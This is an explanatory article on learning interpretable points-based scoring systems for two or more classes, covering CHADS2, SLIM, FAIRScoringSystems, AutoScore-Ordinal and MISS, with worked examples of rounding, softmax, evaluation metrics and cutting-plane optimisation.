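# Interpretable scoring systems for problems with several classes: how they are learned from data and how well their claims are tested

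## What a scoring system is, and what changes with three or more classes

A scoring system is a predictive model simple enough to work out by hand. It adds a few small whole-number points for the features present in a case and predicts from the total. Doctors use scoring systems to estimate the risk of death in intensive care, parole boards the risk of a new offence, and lenders the risk of default. Nearly all well-known scoring systems answer a yes-or-no question, and most research concerns that two-class case.

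CHADS2 is a two-class scoring system that estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Its name is an acronym of its five features.

| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Congestive heart failure | 1 |
| Hypertension | 1 |
| Age 75 or over | 1 |
| Diabetes | 1 |
| Earlier stroke or transient ischaemic attack | 2 |

| Total | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
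| Strokes per 100 patient-years | 1.9 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 5.9 | 8.5 | 12.5 | 18.2 |

A woman of 78 with high blood pressure and diabetes who has never had heart failure or a stroke gets one point for her age and one for each of the two conditions. Her total is three, for which the lower table gives a rate of 5.9 strokes per 100 patient-years. That is roughly a 6% chance of a stroke within a year if she takes no anti-clotting drug. An earlier stroke would have added two points and raised the rate to 12.5.

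The rates come from *Validation of clinical classification schemes for predicting stroke* (Gage, Waterman and colleagues, 2001), which used insurance claims to follow 1,733 American patients aged 65 to 95 who had left hospital without a prescription for the blood thinner warfarin. Of these patients, 94 were readmitted with an ischaemic stroke. The stroke rate rose by a factor of about 1.5 with each extra point. There were little data for the highest totals, and the 95% confidence interval for a total of 6 runs from 10.5 to 27.4.

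CHADS2 uses only binary features, which are conditions that are either true or false of a case. Age enters as "75 or over", so patients aged 40 and 74 both get zero points for it. The model is also sparse, meaning it uses only a few features (sparse models typically use five to ten). A scorecard is a scoring system with a single column of points, for one class or one yes-or-no outcome.

Many scorecards also have a bias, the points a case starts with before anyone counts a feature. Rudin and Ustun, in *Optimized Scoring Systems*, give a two-class example that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again within three years. It adds a point for two or more prior arrests, another for five or more, another for a prior arrest under a local ordinance, and another for release between the ages of 18 and 24. It takes one off for release at 40 or later. The printed risks run from 11.9%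 for a total of −1 to 95.3% for a total of 4, and they follow the logistic formula

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{total}-1)}}.$$

The −1 in the exponent is the bias. A prisoner with none of the five features has a total of 0 and a predicted risk of 26.9%.

A scorecard need not give probabilities. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, reproduce one for sleep apnoea that has only a threshold, where a patient with more than 1 point goes for a diagnostic test. Patients get 4 points for being 60 or over and 4 for hypertension, and lose 6 for being female. A woman of 65 with hypertension and no other listed feature therefore scores 2 and goes for the test.

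Researchers usually contrast scorecards with black boxes, which are models whose calculations a person cannot follow because they are too complex or their owners keep them secret. They often pair a black box with a post-hoc explanation, in which a second method accounts for the model's prediction after training. A scorecard needs no second method because the points are the whole calculation. Whether people understand it better for that reason is an empirical question.

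### How people made scores before optimisation

*Parole Prediction* (Schuessler, 1955) traces the idea to Hornell Hart, who proposed in 1923 that parole boards score candidates and look up the risk of violation for each score. The sociologist Ernest Burgess did this in 1928 with the records of 3,000 men paroled from three Illinois prisons. He sorted the men on 21 items, such as type of offence and number of associates. A man got one point for each item that put him in a category with a lower violation rate than the overall rate. In the published table, 1.5% of the men with 16 to 21 points violated parole, compared with 76% of those with 2 to 4 points, although that group had only 25 men.

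Critics objected almost at once that Burgess gave every item the same weight, but George Vold compared weighted and unweighted scores on 1,192 Minnesota cases and found that they ranked the men in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.92. Lloyd Ohlin later showed that 12 items predicted as well as the original 21, an early argument for sparsity. Still, Ohlin and Otis Dudley Duncan found that 22 published tables cut prediction errors by an average of only 16% compared with making the same prediction for everybody.

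Medicine relied more on expert choice. Ustun and Rudin (2019), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, describe CHADS2 as the work of a panel of experts who used data only to check the result. That seems fair for the points, but the *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias* traces the features to data on patients without anticoagulants in two sets of randomised trials.

A third tradition starts from logistic regression, a statistical method that fits a decimal weight, or coefficient, to each feature and turns the weighted sum into a probability. SAPS II, a score for the risk of death in intensive care, uses coefficients multiplied by 10 and rounded to the nearest integer. TIMI, a cardiac score, is a count of how many of the features selected by regression are present.

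### What rounding does to a prediction

An example with three made-up coefficients shows the danger. Suppose a regression gives features X and Y a weight of 0.4 each and feature Z a weight of −0.6, with no bias, and predicts "yes" when the weighted sum is above zero.

| | X | Y | Z | Sum when all three are present | Prediction | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.2 | yes | 55% |
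| Rounded | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | no | 27% |
| Rescaled, then rounded | 3 | 3 | −5 | 1 | yes | 73% |

Plain rounding removes X and Y, exaggerates the weight of Z and reverses the answer. The common remedy is to scale up the weights before rounding, here so that the largest becomes 5 in size. This restores the answer but distorts the probabilities. A case with only feature X had a 60% chance of "yes" under the original weights, but has a 95% chance under the rescaled ones if the formula for converting scores to probabilities isn't adjusted.

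The same thing happens with real data. Ustun and Rudin built two-class scorecards with at most five features and points between −5 and 5 on six public datasets. One task was to predict which people in a 1994 US census sample earned more than $50,000. On people held out of training, the average gap between predicted risk and observed frequency was 10.5 percentage points after plain rounding, 19.5 after rescaled rounding, and 25.4 when every selected feature got plus or minus one point. A direct computer search for the best whole-number points brought the gap down to 2.6 percentage points. The shortcuts harmed the ranking of people from low to high risk much less than they harmed the probabilities, which may be why the errors in the probabilities so often went unnoticed. The comparison is slightly unfair to practitioners, who adjust their scores by hand in ways that the automated baselines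 left out.

SLIM and its successors get better results by treating the choice of points as an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. This is slow because the learning method must achieve discrete coefficients, sparsity and accuracy at the same time, according to a survey of the field in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026).

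### Why one total fails for unordered classes

With two classes there is only one comparison to make, so a single total is enough, and a threshold on it separates "no" from "yes". If there are more classes and they are ordered, the same total can be used with more thresholds. For example, doctors often read a CHADS2 score of 0 as low risk, 1 as moderate and 2 or more as high, according to *A case-based approach to implementing guidelines for stroke prevention*.

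A single total works less well when the classes have no natural order. Suppose a clinic must choose between diagnoses A, B and C, with low totals meaning A, middle totals B and high totals C. A symptom that is the hallmark of B should raise the total for a patient who otherwise looks like a case of A, but lower it for a patient who otherwise looks like a case of C. A fixed number of points cannot do both. Reordering the diagnoses does not help, because the same problem arises with the hallmark of whichever diagnosis is in the middle. Graded classes mostly avoid this problem, since a symptom that makes moderate disease more likely than mild disease usually also makes severe disease more likely than moderate.

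The additive rules in *Medical Heuristic Learning* (2026) still assign each class to an interval of a single total. They partly get around the problem by allowing points for conditions that combine several features, such as "hallmark of B together with signs of A", but these conditions lengthen the list a reader has to keep in mind.

*MISS* (Grzeszczyk, Trzciński and Sitek, 2024) describes three ways to build a scoring system for several classes. A developer can train one scorecard per class, each separating that class from all the others (one-versus-rest). If the classes have a natural order, a single score divided into ranges is enough. Otherwise, the developer can use a single points table in which all classes share the same feature rows and each class has its own column of points. The MISS method learns a table of this kind. In 2021, Rudin and colleagues had judged linear scores "not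 particularly useful for multiclass problems" and recommended rule-based models such as decision trees instead.

The extra columns greatly enlarge the search. Choosing 5 of 30 features and giving each non-zero points from −5 to 5 allows about 14 billion scorecards, not counting the choice of bias. A three-column table under the same limits allows roughly 6 × 10²⁰, although many are equivalent.

### From several totals to probabilities

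A made-up table for the three diagnoses shows how separate columns remove the contradiction.

| Binary feature | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hallmark of B | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Sign of C | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Bias | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The table now predicts B for a patient with the hallmark of B, whether the patient also has the sign of A or the sign of C. With the sign of A, the patient scores 2 for A, 3 for B and 0 for C. With the sign of C, the scores are 1, 3 and 2.

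Softmax turns such scores into probabilities. It raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

For scores of 2, 3 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 20.09 and 1, which sum to 28.47. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.259 for A, 0.705 for B and 0.035 for C. A user who wants only the predicted class can skip this calculation, because the class with the highest score always has the highest probability.

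Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same number to every column of a row doesn't change the predicted probabilities. To interpret two points for A, a reader needs to see how many points the same row gives B and C. With two classes there is only one difference, and softmax reduces to the logistic formula, so one column is enough for a yes-or-no question.

Cross-entropy loss measures how well the probabilities fit the training data. For one case, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the true class. If the first patient really has B, the loss is −ln 0.705, or 0.349. It would be 1.349 if the truth were A and 3.349 if it were C, so the loss is largest for confident mistakes. The training loss is the average over all cases. If a second patient has only the sign of C, and so scores 1, 0 and 2, and really has C, the loss for that patient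 is 0.408 and the average for the two is 0.378.

### Measures of performance

Accuracy is the share of cases that a model classifies correctly. It can be high even if the model always predicts the same class, as long as that class is common.

F1 is calculated for one class at a time. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct) and recall (the share of the class's true members that the model identifies).

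AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score ranks cases. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Medical papers often report the closely related c statistic. Gage and colleagues found a c statistic of 0.82 for CHADS2, against 0.68 and 0.74 for the two older schemes they had combined to make it.

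Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Expected calibration error (ECE) summarises it by grouping cases with the same score or similar predictions, then averaging the gaps between predicted and observed frequency, weighted by group size. A low ECE can be misleading. On a telemarketing dataset in which 11.3% of customers opened an account, Ustun and Rudin found that plain rounding had removed every feature from the model, so it predicted 11.9% for everybody. Its ECE on the training data was 0.6%, the best of all the methods they compared, but its AUC was 0.5, which is no better than chance.

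The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcomes, and it reflects both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart. With several classes, each case contributes the sum of its squared differences over the classes. If B is right, the first patient above contributes 0.259² + 0.295² + 0.035², or about 0.155.

F1, AUC and ECE were first defined for two classes. Researchers extend them to more by treating each class in turn as "yes" and the rest as "no", then averaging the results. Grzeszczyk and colleagues weight this average by the number of cases in each class, so a model can do badly on a rare diagnosis without lowering the reported figure much.

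## One scorecard for each class, or one score cut into ranges

Separate scorecards for each class and single scores cut into ranges both build on methods made for two classes. FAIRScoringSystems, which learns a scorecard for each class, extends SLIM (Supersparse Linear Integer Model), and AutoScore-Ordinal, which cuts one score into ranges, extends AutoScore.

### SLIM, the two-class starting point

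Ustun and Rudin (2015), in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems*, look for the scorecard with the lowest value of

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[y_i s_i \le 0\right] + C_0\,\lVert\lambda\rVert_0 + \epsilon\,\lVert\lambda\rVert_1 .$$

Here *N* is the number of training cases and *s* is a case's total, including the bias. The true answer *y* is 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", and the model predicts "yes" when the total is above zero. The product of *y* and *s* is therefore positive only when the prediction is right, and the first term is the share of training cases that the scorecard gets wrong. The second term adds a penalty, C₀, for every feature with non-zero points. The third adds up the sizes of the points, with a weight ε small enough that it never reduces accuracy or adds a feature. It only breaks ties, so SLIM gives two features 1 point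 each instead of 2 each when the predictions are the same.

The penalty C₀ sets how many training errors a feature must prevent to stay in the model. With 1,000 training cases and a C₀ of 0.005, SLIM drops a feature unless removing it would cause more than five extra errors, even after the solver readjusts the other points. If C₀ is less than 1/(number of cases × number of features), SLIM loses no training accuracy and removes only features that don't affect it.

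Counting errors is awkward for most learning methods because the count jumps when a total crosses zero. An integer program copes by giving each case an error variable ψ that can only be 0 or 1, with the constraint

$$M_i\,\psi_i \ge \gamma - y_i s_i .$$

If γ is 0.5 and a case's true answer is "yes", a total of 2 makes the right-hand side −1.5, so the error variable can stay at 0. A total of −1 makes the right-hand side 1.5, so the variable has to be 1. The constant *M* only needs to be large enough for a 1 to satisfy the constraint. Since the points have fixed limits, SLIM can calculate a suitable *M* instead of using an arbitrary, very large one, which helps the solver prove sooner that no better scorecard exists.

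Typical limits are points from −10 to 10 and at most ten features. Users can add other rules because the program already has a 0-or-1 variable for whether each feature is used. A hospital could require that hypertension and heart attack appear only if stroke does too. It could also cap the share of healthy people that the scorecard flags, and ask for the model that catches the most sick people under that cap. This matters when a disease is rare, because a model can then be accurate without ever predicting it. A feature can also be penalized for missing data. If 100 of 1,000 values are missing and have been filled in with estimates, Ustun and Rudin would include that feature only if it prevented 100 more errors than usual.

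Large datasets slow the search, so Ustun and Rudin also propose a way to shrink them first. Their method repeatedly solves an easier version of the problem, each time forcing the opposite prediction for one training case. If this raises the easier problem's loss beyond a set margin, all optimal scorecards must give that case the same prediction, so the developer can discard the case without changing the solution.

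SLIM does not estimate probabilities. It penalises a case that lands just on the wrong side of zero as much as one that is wrong by ten points, so the size of a total has no fixed meaning. Its successor, RiskSLIM, optimises probabilities instead, and *Buffered AUC maximization for scoring systems via mixed-integer optimization* (2026) extends this work by optimising a variant of AUC. All three methods are for two classes.

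### FAIRScoringSystems trains the scorecards together

Rouzot, Ferry and Huguet (2023), in *Learning Optimal Fair Scoring Systems for Multi-Class Classification*, extend SLIM to any number of unordered classes. Their program chooses a matrix of whole-number points from −9 to 9, with one set of points for each class. A case gets a total for every class, and the highest total wins. Each training case still has a single error variable, *z*, but the constraint on it now compares classes. For a case whose true class is *k*,

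$$s_{i,k} - s_{i,k'} \ge -M_i\,z_i \quad \text{for every other class } k'.$$

The error variable can be 0 only if the true class has a higher total than every other class, and otherwise it must be 1. A small deduction that grows down the list of classes breaks ties in favour of the class listed earlier.

The program minimises either the overall error rate or the average of the error rates for each class. It also penalises non-zero points, but the penalty is so small that a shorter model never justifies an extra error. Sparsity comes mainly from a hard limit on the number of rows in each class's scorecard.

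Rouzot and colleagues give an example that sorts a company's customers into four anonymous segments. Each scorecard has at most four rows, including the starting points. The table below shows the four scorecards side by side, with blanks where a scorecard does not use a feature. It omits one row of segment B's scorecard, for customers who have ever married, because the customer scored here never has.

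| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting points | 9 | −9 | 2 | 1 |
| Graduated | 9 | 9 | 9 | |
| Work experience of one year or less | −9 | 6 | | −4 |
| Low spending | | | | 9 |
| Belongs to "category 6" | −9 | | 9 | 9 |

Suppose this customer is a graduate with one year of work experience and low spending, and does not belong to category 6. The totals are 9 for A, 6 for B, 11 for C and 6 for D, so the model predicts C. If the customer belonged to A, the error variable would be 1, even though A scores higher than B and D. Without the degree, A, B and C would each lose 9 points, D would still have 6, and the model would predict D.

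This model's accuracy is 44.95%, but Rouzot and colleagues do not specify whether they measured it on training or held-out customers. That is well above guessing but not impressive. In the version of the same data that Grzeszczyk and colleagues use, the largest of the four segments holds 28% of customers, so always predicting that segment would be right 28% of the time.

The example also obeys a fairness constraint. Rouzot and colleagues let the user name a protected group and a set of sensitive labels, meaning the outcomes that matter most to people's lives. Here the protected group is women and the sensitive label is A. The constraint, known as equal opportunity, looks only at customers who truly belong to A and compares how often the model recognises the women and the men among them:

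$$\left|P(\hat y = A \mid \text{woman},\, y = A) - P(\hat y = A \mid \text{man},\, y = A)\right| \le 0.01 .$$

The model's actual gap is 0.57 percentage points. The program can instead equalise how often each group gets a label regardless of the truth (statistical parity), or how often it gets the label wrongly (predictive equality). Applying a constraint only to sensitive labels avoids reducing accuracy to equalise labels that affect people little. But the solver enforces the limit on the training data, so the gap may be larger for new customers.

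The experiments used three datasets:

| Dataset | Cases | Binary features | Classes | Protected group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 800 | 6 | 3 | cases with feature 1 |
| Wine quality | 6,497 | 25 | good, medium, bad | red wines |
| Customer segments | 6,665 | 29 | A, B, C, D | women |

Rouzot and colleagues gave each run one processor core and one hour, and averaged the results over five splits into training and test data. Their accuracy baseline was a linear support vector machine (SVM), which also adds up weighted features but can use any decimal weights and any number of features. Their fairness baseline always predicted the most common class, which treats everyone the same. For the wines they used balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class. Because 77% of the wines are "medium", always predicting "medium" gives 77% accuracy but only 33% balanced accuracy.

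Rouzot and colleagues varied the limit from one to ten rows per class. Very tight limits reduced accuracy considerably, while moderate ones gave what they judge to be good performance. They plot these results instead of tabulating them, so the exact loss relative to the SVM is hard to determine. In a second experiment, they tightened the statistical parity limit step by step and found that the scorecards could be substantially fairer than the SVM, which had no fairness constraint, while still classifying well.

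The solver found provably optimal scorecards in every accuracy-and-sparsity run on the synthetic data. On the wine data, the optimality gap, the proven maximum relative distance from the best possible training objective, stayed below 0.1%. Rouzot and colleagues don't report the gap for the customer data, and they acknowledge that proofs are hard to obtain when a dataset has many cases and features and no linear rule separates the classes. If time runs out, the user still gets a model that meets every constraint.

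### Why separately trained scores are not comparable

FAIRScoringSystems learns all the scorecards in one program, whose central constraint compares their totals. It minimises a count of errors, as SLIM does, and does not fit probabilities. Grzeszczyk and colleagues are wrong to describe it as a one-versus-rest use of RiskSLIM, with a separate model for each class. The mistake about separate models is the more important one, and it is easy to make because Rouzot and colleagues themselves call their approach "one-vs-all". The one-versus-rest baseline that Grzeszczyk and colleagues built for their benchmarks does train a separate RiskSLIM model for each class, so its results are not evidence about FAIRScoringSystems.

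In a true one-versus-rest system, nothing in training compares one class's scorecard with another's. Suppose the scorecards for A and B both give probabilities through the logistic formula, and a patient gets these scores:

| | Scorecard for A | Scorecard for B |
|---|---|---|
| Points from features | 3 | 2 |
| Bias | −4 | 0 |
| Total | −1 | 2 |
| Probability of the class | 27% | 88% |

The biases change which class scores highest. A doctor who compared only the points from the features would choose A, by 3 to 2, but A's scorecard starts from −4, perhaps because A is rare, and 3 points are not enough to make up for that.

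Adding the biases solves the problem in this example because both scorecards turn totals into probabilities with the same formula. The two models are still inconsistent, since their probabilities sum to 115% even before a third class is included. Two scorecards can both give a positive result for the same patient, or all of them can give a negative one, and the user then needs another rule to choose a class.

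When SLIM trains scorecards separately, their totals can't be compared reliably, even with biases included, because SLIM only checks which side of zero a total falls on. One scorecard might express its rule with points of 1 and 2 and another with points of 7 and 9, so a total of 7 on the second may be no stronger evidence than a total of 1 on the first. In joint training, the program has to fix the scales relative to each other, because changing one scorecard's scale can change the predictions. In the customer example, tripling all of C's points would move some customers from other segments into C and change the number of errors.

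The totals in FAIRScoringSystems can therefore be compared to choose a winner, but they are not calibrated. C's lead of 11 to 9 over A does not correspond to any particular probability, because the program never rewards confidence or penalises overconfidence. MISS, which learns a single points table, trains on cross-entropy loss to obtain calibrated probabilities.

Separate scorecards also give the user more to read. For three grades of heart disease, Grzeszczyk and colleagues show three five-row one-versus-rest scorecards that together use 11 different binary features, while their single table for the same task uses five. Joint training does not guarantee a short list of features either. FAIRScoringSystems limits the rows for each class, not the number of distinct features, although its customer example needs only five. In *MSL*, Heid, Kornowicz and colleagues address the reader's workload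 differently, with a multiclass scoring list that adds features one at a time.

### AutoScore and its ordered version

*AutoScore* (Xie, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2020) builds two-class medical scores through a series of standard statistical steps and allows a doctor to intervene, but it does not search for the best possible points. The paper tests it on 44,918 intensive care episodes at a Boston hospital; the patient died in hospital in 8.8% of them. A score with nine variables, including age, blood pressure and lactate, reached an AUC of 0.780 on held-out episodes, and logistic regression with all 24 variables reached 0.778. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached 0.785 with the same nine variables and 0.809 with all 24.

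So using points barely reduced performance here, and most of the gap to the best model came from using fewer variables. The count of nine variables understates the size of the model, because AutoScore cuts each variable into several bands with their own points. This makes 42 rows, and totals can reach 162. A nurse looks up only one row per variable, but has to add more numbers than CHADS2 requires.

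*AutoScore-Ordinal* (Saffari, Ning and colleagues, 2022) adapts the pipeline to ordered classes. It first sets aside 10% of the data for choices made during development and 20% for the final test. A random forest trained on the remaining 70% then ranks the variables by how much they help to separate the classes. This ranking ignores the order of the classes.

The next step cuts each numeric variable at its 5th, 20th, 80th and 95th percentiles, which gives up to five bands. Although the model only adds points, it can then treat both low and high values of a variable, such as body temperature, as dangerous.

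Proportional-odds regression supplies the weights. If the classes are numbered from 1 to *J*, it models the probability of being in class *j* or lower as

$$\log\frac{P(Y\le j)}{1-P(Y\le j)} = \theta_j - x^{T}\beta .$$

The weighted sum $x^T\beta$ is the same for every *j*, and only the threshold θ changes, so a higher sum shifts probability toward the higher classes. For example, with three classes and made-up thresholds of 1 and 3, a patient with a weighted sum of 0 has a 73% chance of class 1, 22% of class 2 and 5% of class 3. At a sum of 2 the chances are 27%, 46% and 27%, and at a sum of 4 they are 5%, 22% and 73%.

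To turn the weights into points, the method makes the lowest-risk band of each variable the reference, with zero points, and refits the regression so that no weight is negative. It divides all the weights by the smallest, rounds them, and usually rescales them so that the highest possible total is 100. It repeats these steps with one variable, then two, and so on, and plots performance against the number of variables to help the developer decide how many to include. The developer can also swap variables or replace awkward cut-offs such as 43.7 years with round ones, and the method then recalculates the points. A lookup table gives the share of training cases in each class for each range of totals.

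### The emergency department study

Saffari and colleagues tried the method on 445,989 admissions through the emergency department of Singapore General Hospital between 2008 and 2017. The three classes were patients who were alive and not readmitted within 30 days of discharge (80.7%), those who were alive but readmitted within that time (12.5%), and those who died in hospital or within 30 days of discharge (6.8%).

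They measured performance by averaging two AUCs, one for separating the first class from the other two and one for separating deaths from the rest. A score with eight of the 41 available variables reached 0.758 on the test set. After looking at the plot, they replaced the time patients waited for a bed, which ranked third but added little, with metastatic cancer, a strong predictor that the automatic method had ranked too low, at 14th. The average AUC rose to 0.793.

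| Model | Variables | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| AutoScore-Ordinal, revised | 8 | 0.793 |
| Proportional-odds regression, same variables | 8 | 0.790 |
| Random forest, same variables | 8 | 0.798 |
| Proportional-odds regression, stepwise selection | 35 | 0.815 |
| Proportional-odds regression, LASSO selection | 10 | 0.704 |

As in Boston, rounding to points did not visibly reduce performance. Limiting the score to eight variables lowered performance by about 0.02 compared with the 35-variable regression. Saffari and colleagues also report the generalised c-index, which was 0.564 for the random forest and 0.760 for the points score. That comparison is unfair because they evaluated the forest only on its predicted class, but the points score on its full range of totals.

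The preprint version of *AutoScore-Ordinal* (2022) includes a hypothetical patient:

| Variable | Patient's band | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Time in emergency department | 40 to 80 minutes | 6 |
| Creatinine | 45 to 60 µmol/L | 0 |
| Hospital stays in the past year | 4 or more | 20 |
| Age | 45 to 75 | 13 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 100 to 120 mmHg | 4 |
| Bicarbonate | 17 to 20 mmol/L | 3 |
| Pulse | 70 to 95 beats a minute | 2 |
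| Metastatic cancer | no | 0 |
| Total | | 48 |

Shorter times in the emergency department earn more points, presumably because staff move the sickest patients on first. The score has learned something about how this hospital works as well as about its patients, and that may not carry over to another hospital. Part of the lookup table reads:

| Total | Alive, not readmitted | Alive, readmitted | Died |
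|---|---|---|---|
| 11–15 | 96.2% | 3.5% | 0.3% |
| 31–35 | 79.3% | 14.7% | 6.0% |
| 46–50 | 54.5% | 28.9% | 16.6% |
| 56–60 | 42.7% | 22.7% | 34.6% |
| 66–70 | 25.4% | 19.9% | 54.7% |
| 71–100 | 18.6% | 21.2% | 60.2% |

With a total of 48 points, the patient's most likely outcome is survival without readmission. Metastatic cancer would add 18 points, raising the total to 66, where the most likely outcome is death.

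The score never predicts readmission, because readmission is not the most likely outcome in any row of the full lookup table. For a user who wants only the predicted class, the three-class score works as a two-class one, giving "alive, not readmitted" up to a total of 60 and "died" above it. Saffari and colleagues acknowledge this and ask for improvements before anyone uses the score on patients. The regression formula makes the problem likely whenever the middle class is narrow. With three classes, the middle one can be the most probable only if the two thresholds are more than 2 ln 2 (about 1.39) apart.

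### When one scale fails

A single score assumes that each feature moves patients up or down the scale by the same amount at every threshold. Saffari and colleagues tested this assumption for each variable separately and rejected it every time. With over 300,000 training cases, such a test would detect even a trivial departure, so the result alone does not show that the assumption does much harm. The published patient counts suggest that some departures are large. Patients with metastatic cancer have about 4.5 times the odds of readmission or death as patients without it, but about 9.2 times the odds of death. Patients with kidney disease have about 2.5 times the odds of readmission or death, but only about 1.7 times the odds of death. These ratios are not adjusted for other variables, but a single number of points cannot match both ratios for either disease.

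The averages for each class show where the trouble lies:

| | Alive, not readmitted | Alive, readmitted | Died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metastatic cancer | 5.1% | 10.2% | 36.3% |
| Kidney disease | 17.2% | 36.5% | 29.2% |
| Diabetes with complications | 21.3% | 36.0% | 26.7% |
| Hospital stays in the past year (mean) | 0.62 | 2.66 | 1.44 |

Metastatic cancer becomes more common from each class to the next, so it suits a single scale. Frequent hospital stays mainly mark patients who will be readmitted, but the score gives 20 points for four or more stays, the second-highest number in the table, and those points count towards death as much as towards readmission. This is the "hallmark of B" problem from the example of the three diagnoses. It arises here even though the classes have an obvious order of severity, from "well" to "readmitted" to "dead", because repeated returns to hospital are not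 simply an intermediate stage on the way to death.

Cutting one score into ranges is still safer when the classes are grades of a single disease. Before training, a developer can roughly check whether this approach suits the data by seeing whether each important feature becomes steadily more or less common from one class to the next. If a feature is most common in a middle class, a single score may fit poorly.

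Changing the regression formula does not remove the difficulty. *A universal AutoScore framework to develop interpretable scoring systems* (Xie, Ning and colleagues, 2023) combines the two-class, ordered and survival-time methods in one software package and lets users replace the logistic curve with either of two alternatives. Each alternative changes how totals are converted to probabilities, but there is still only one total. Letting a feature have different points at each threshold would address the problem directly. With three classes, this would require two columns of points, the same number that an unordered points table needs when one class is set to zero.

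## One points table for all classes, learned by integer programming

MISS (Multiclass Interpretable Scoring Systems), published by Grzeszczyk and colleagues in January 2024, learns a single points table for all classes. It is essentially RiskSLIM, the two-class method that optimises probabilities, with more columns in its points table. The search for the best table is easiest to follow with two classes.

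### What MISS minimises

MISS looks for the table of points λ with the lowest value of

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_{i,y_i} + C_0\sum_{j=1}^{D}\mathbb{1}\left[\lambda_{j,k}\ne 0 \text{ for at least one class } k\right].$$

Here $p_{i,y_i}$ is the softmax probability that the table gives to the true class of training case *i*, so the first term is the cross-entropy loss. The second term adds a penalty of C₀ for each of the *D* binary features whose row contains any non-zero points, with no penalty for biases.

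MISS applies the same penalty to a row whether one class uses it or all of them do. Once one class needs a feature, the others can use it without adding to the penalty, which keeps the list of features short. But setting only some of a row's points to zero doesn't reduce the penalty, and MISS's tables contain few zeros.

In the published experiments, points range from −5 to 5, biases range from −20 to 20, and a table has at most five rows. The penalty per row, C₀, is 0.000001. If the best five-row table has a loss of 0.700 and the best four-row table has a loss of 0.701, the fifth row stays, because it lowers the loss by 0.001 and adds only 0.000001 to the penalty. Ustun and Rudin prove for two classes that, when the penalty is small enough, the best solution is the shortest of the models with the lowest possible loss. The penalty therefore removes only rows that barely reduce the loss, and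 the five-row limit is almost the only thing that keeps the table short.

Grzeszczyk and colleagues chose these limits after trying others on data from 353 patients examined for pulmonary hypertension (high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs). Points larger than 5 made little difference, and tables with more than five rows generalised less well. As with SLIM, a user can add further rules, such as requiring that a high body mass index give more points to cancer than to any other class.

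### How RiskSLIM searches for the best scorecard

RiskSLIM minimises the same kind of objective for a scorecard with a single column, where cross-entropy reduces to the logistic loss. This loss is a curve, and integer programming solvers are fastest with straight lines, so RiskSLIM replaces the curve with tangents, called cuts. The loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, so its tangents never rise above it. The highest cut at any point therefore never overestimates the loss there, and it gets closer to the true loss as the solver adds cuts.

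A made-up example with one feature and no bias shows how this leads to a proof. The feature can have any whole number of points λ from −5 to 5, and two thirds of the training cases that have it are "yes". At λ = 0, the loss is 0.693. Its slope is the predicted share of "yes" minus the true share, here 0.5 − 0.667 = −0.167, so the first cut is the line 0.693 − 0.167λ. The solver then picks the λ where the under-estimate is lowest, calculates the true loss and adds a cut there, and repeats.

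| Cut added at λ = | λ with the lowest under-estimate | No loss can be below | True loss at that λ | Lowest true loss so far | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 1.673 | 0.693 | 100% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.526 | 0.647 | 0.647 | 19% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.647 | 0.647 | 0.647 | 0% |

After three cuts, the under-estimate equals the true loss at λ = 1, so one point is the best choice. The solver did not need to calculate the loss for the other eight values.

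This simple procedure becomes too slow when there are many features. Before each new cut, the solver must finish an integer program to find the lowest under-estimate, because a half-finished search gives no valid lower bound. Each cut makes the next search harder. On a synthetic two-class dataset with 20 features and 50,000 cases, Ustun and Rudin found that the procedure stalled at its 86th round, and after six hours it had only a poor scorecard and a large gap.

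Their remedy, the lattice cutting-plane algorithm, adds cuts during a single branch-and-bound search, which repeatedly divides the set of possible scorecards into regions. For each region, the solver ignores the whole-number requirement and finds the lowest under-estimate, which it can do quickly. This value is a lower bound, since no scorecard in the region can do better. If the solution contains a fraction, say 2.4 points for diabetes, the solver splits the region into one part with at most 2 points for diabetes and another with at least 3. If all the points are whole numbers, it calculates the true loss from the training data and adds a cut. It discards any region whose lower bound is worse than the best scorecard found so far. The lowest bound among the remaining regions is the bound for the whole problem.

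Because the algorithm adds cuts only at whole-number solutions, it rarely has to go through the data. Calculating cuts took less than 1% of the running time on Ustun and Rudin's six real datasets, and for a fixed number of features the running time grows in proportion to the number of cases. On the synthetic dataset on which the simple procedure failed, the new algorithm took nine minutes and 4,655 cuts to find a scorecard whose objective was within 10% of the best possible, and it spent the rest of its time narrowing the gap.

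### From one column to several

Cross-entropy remains convex with three or more classes, so cutting planes still work. Its slope for each entry in the table is the predicted share of cases with both the feature and the class, minus the true share. But the search is larger, because a three-class table has three times as many whole numbers to find as a two-class scorecard.

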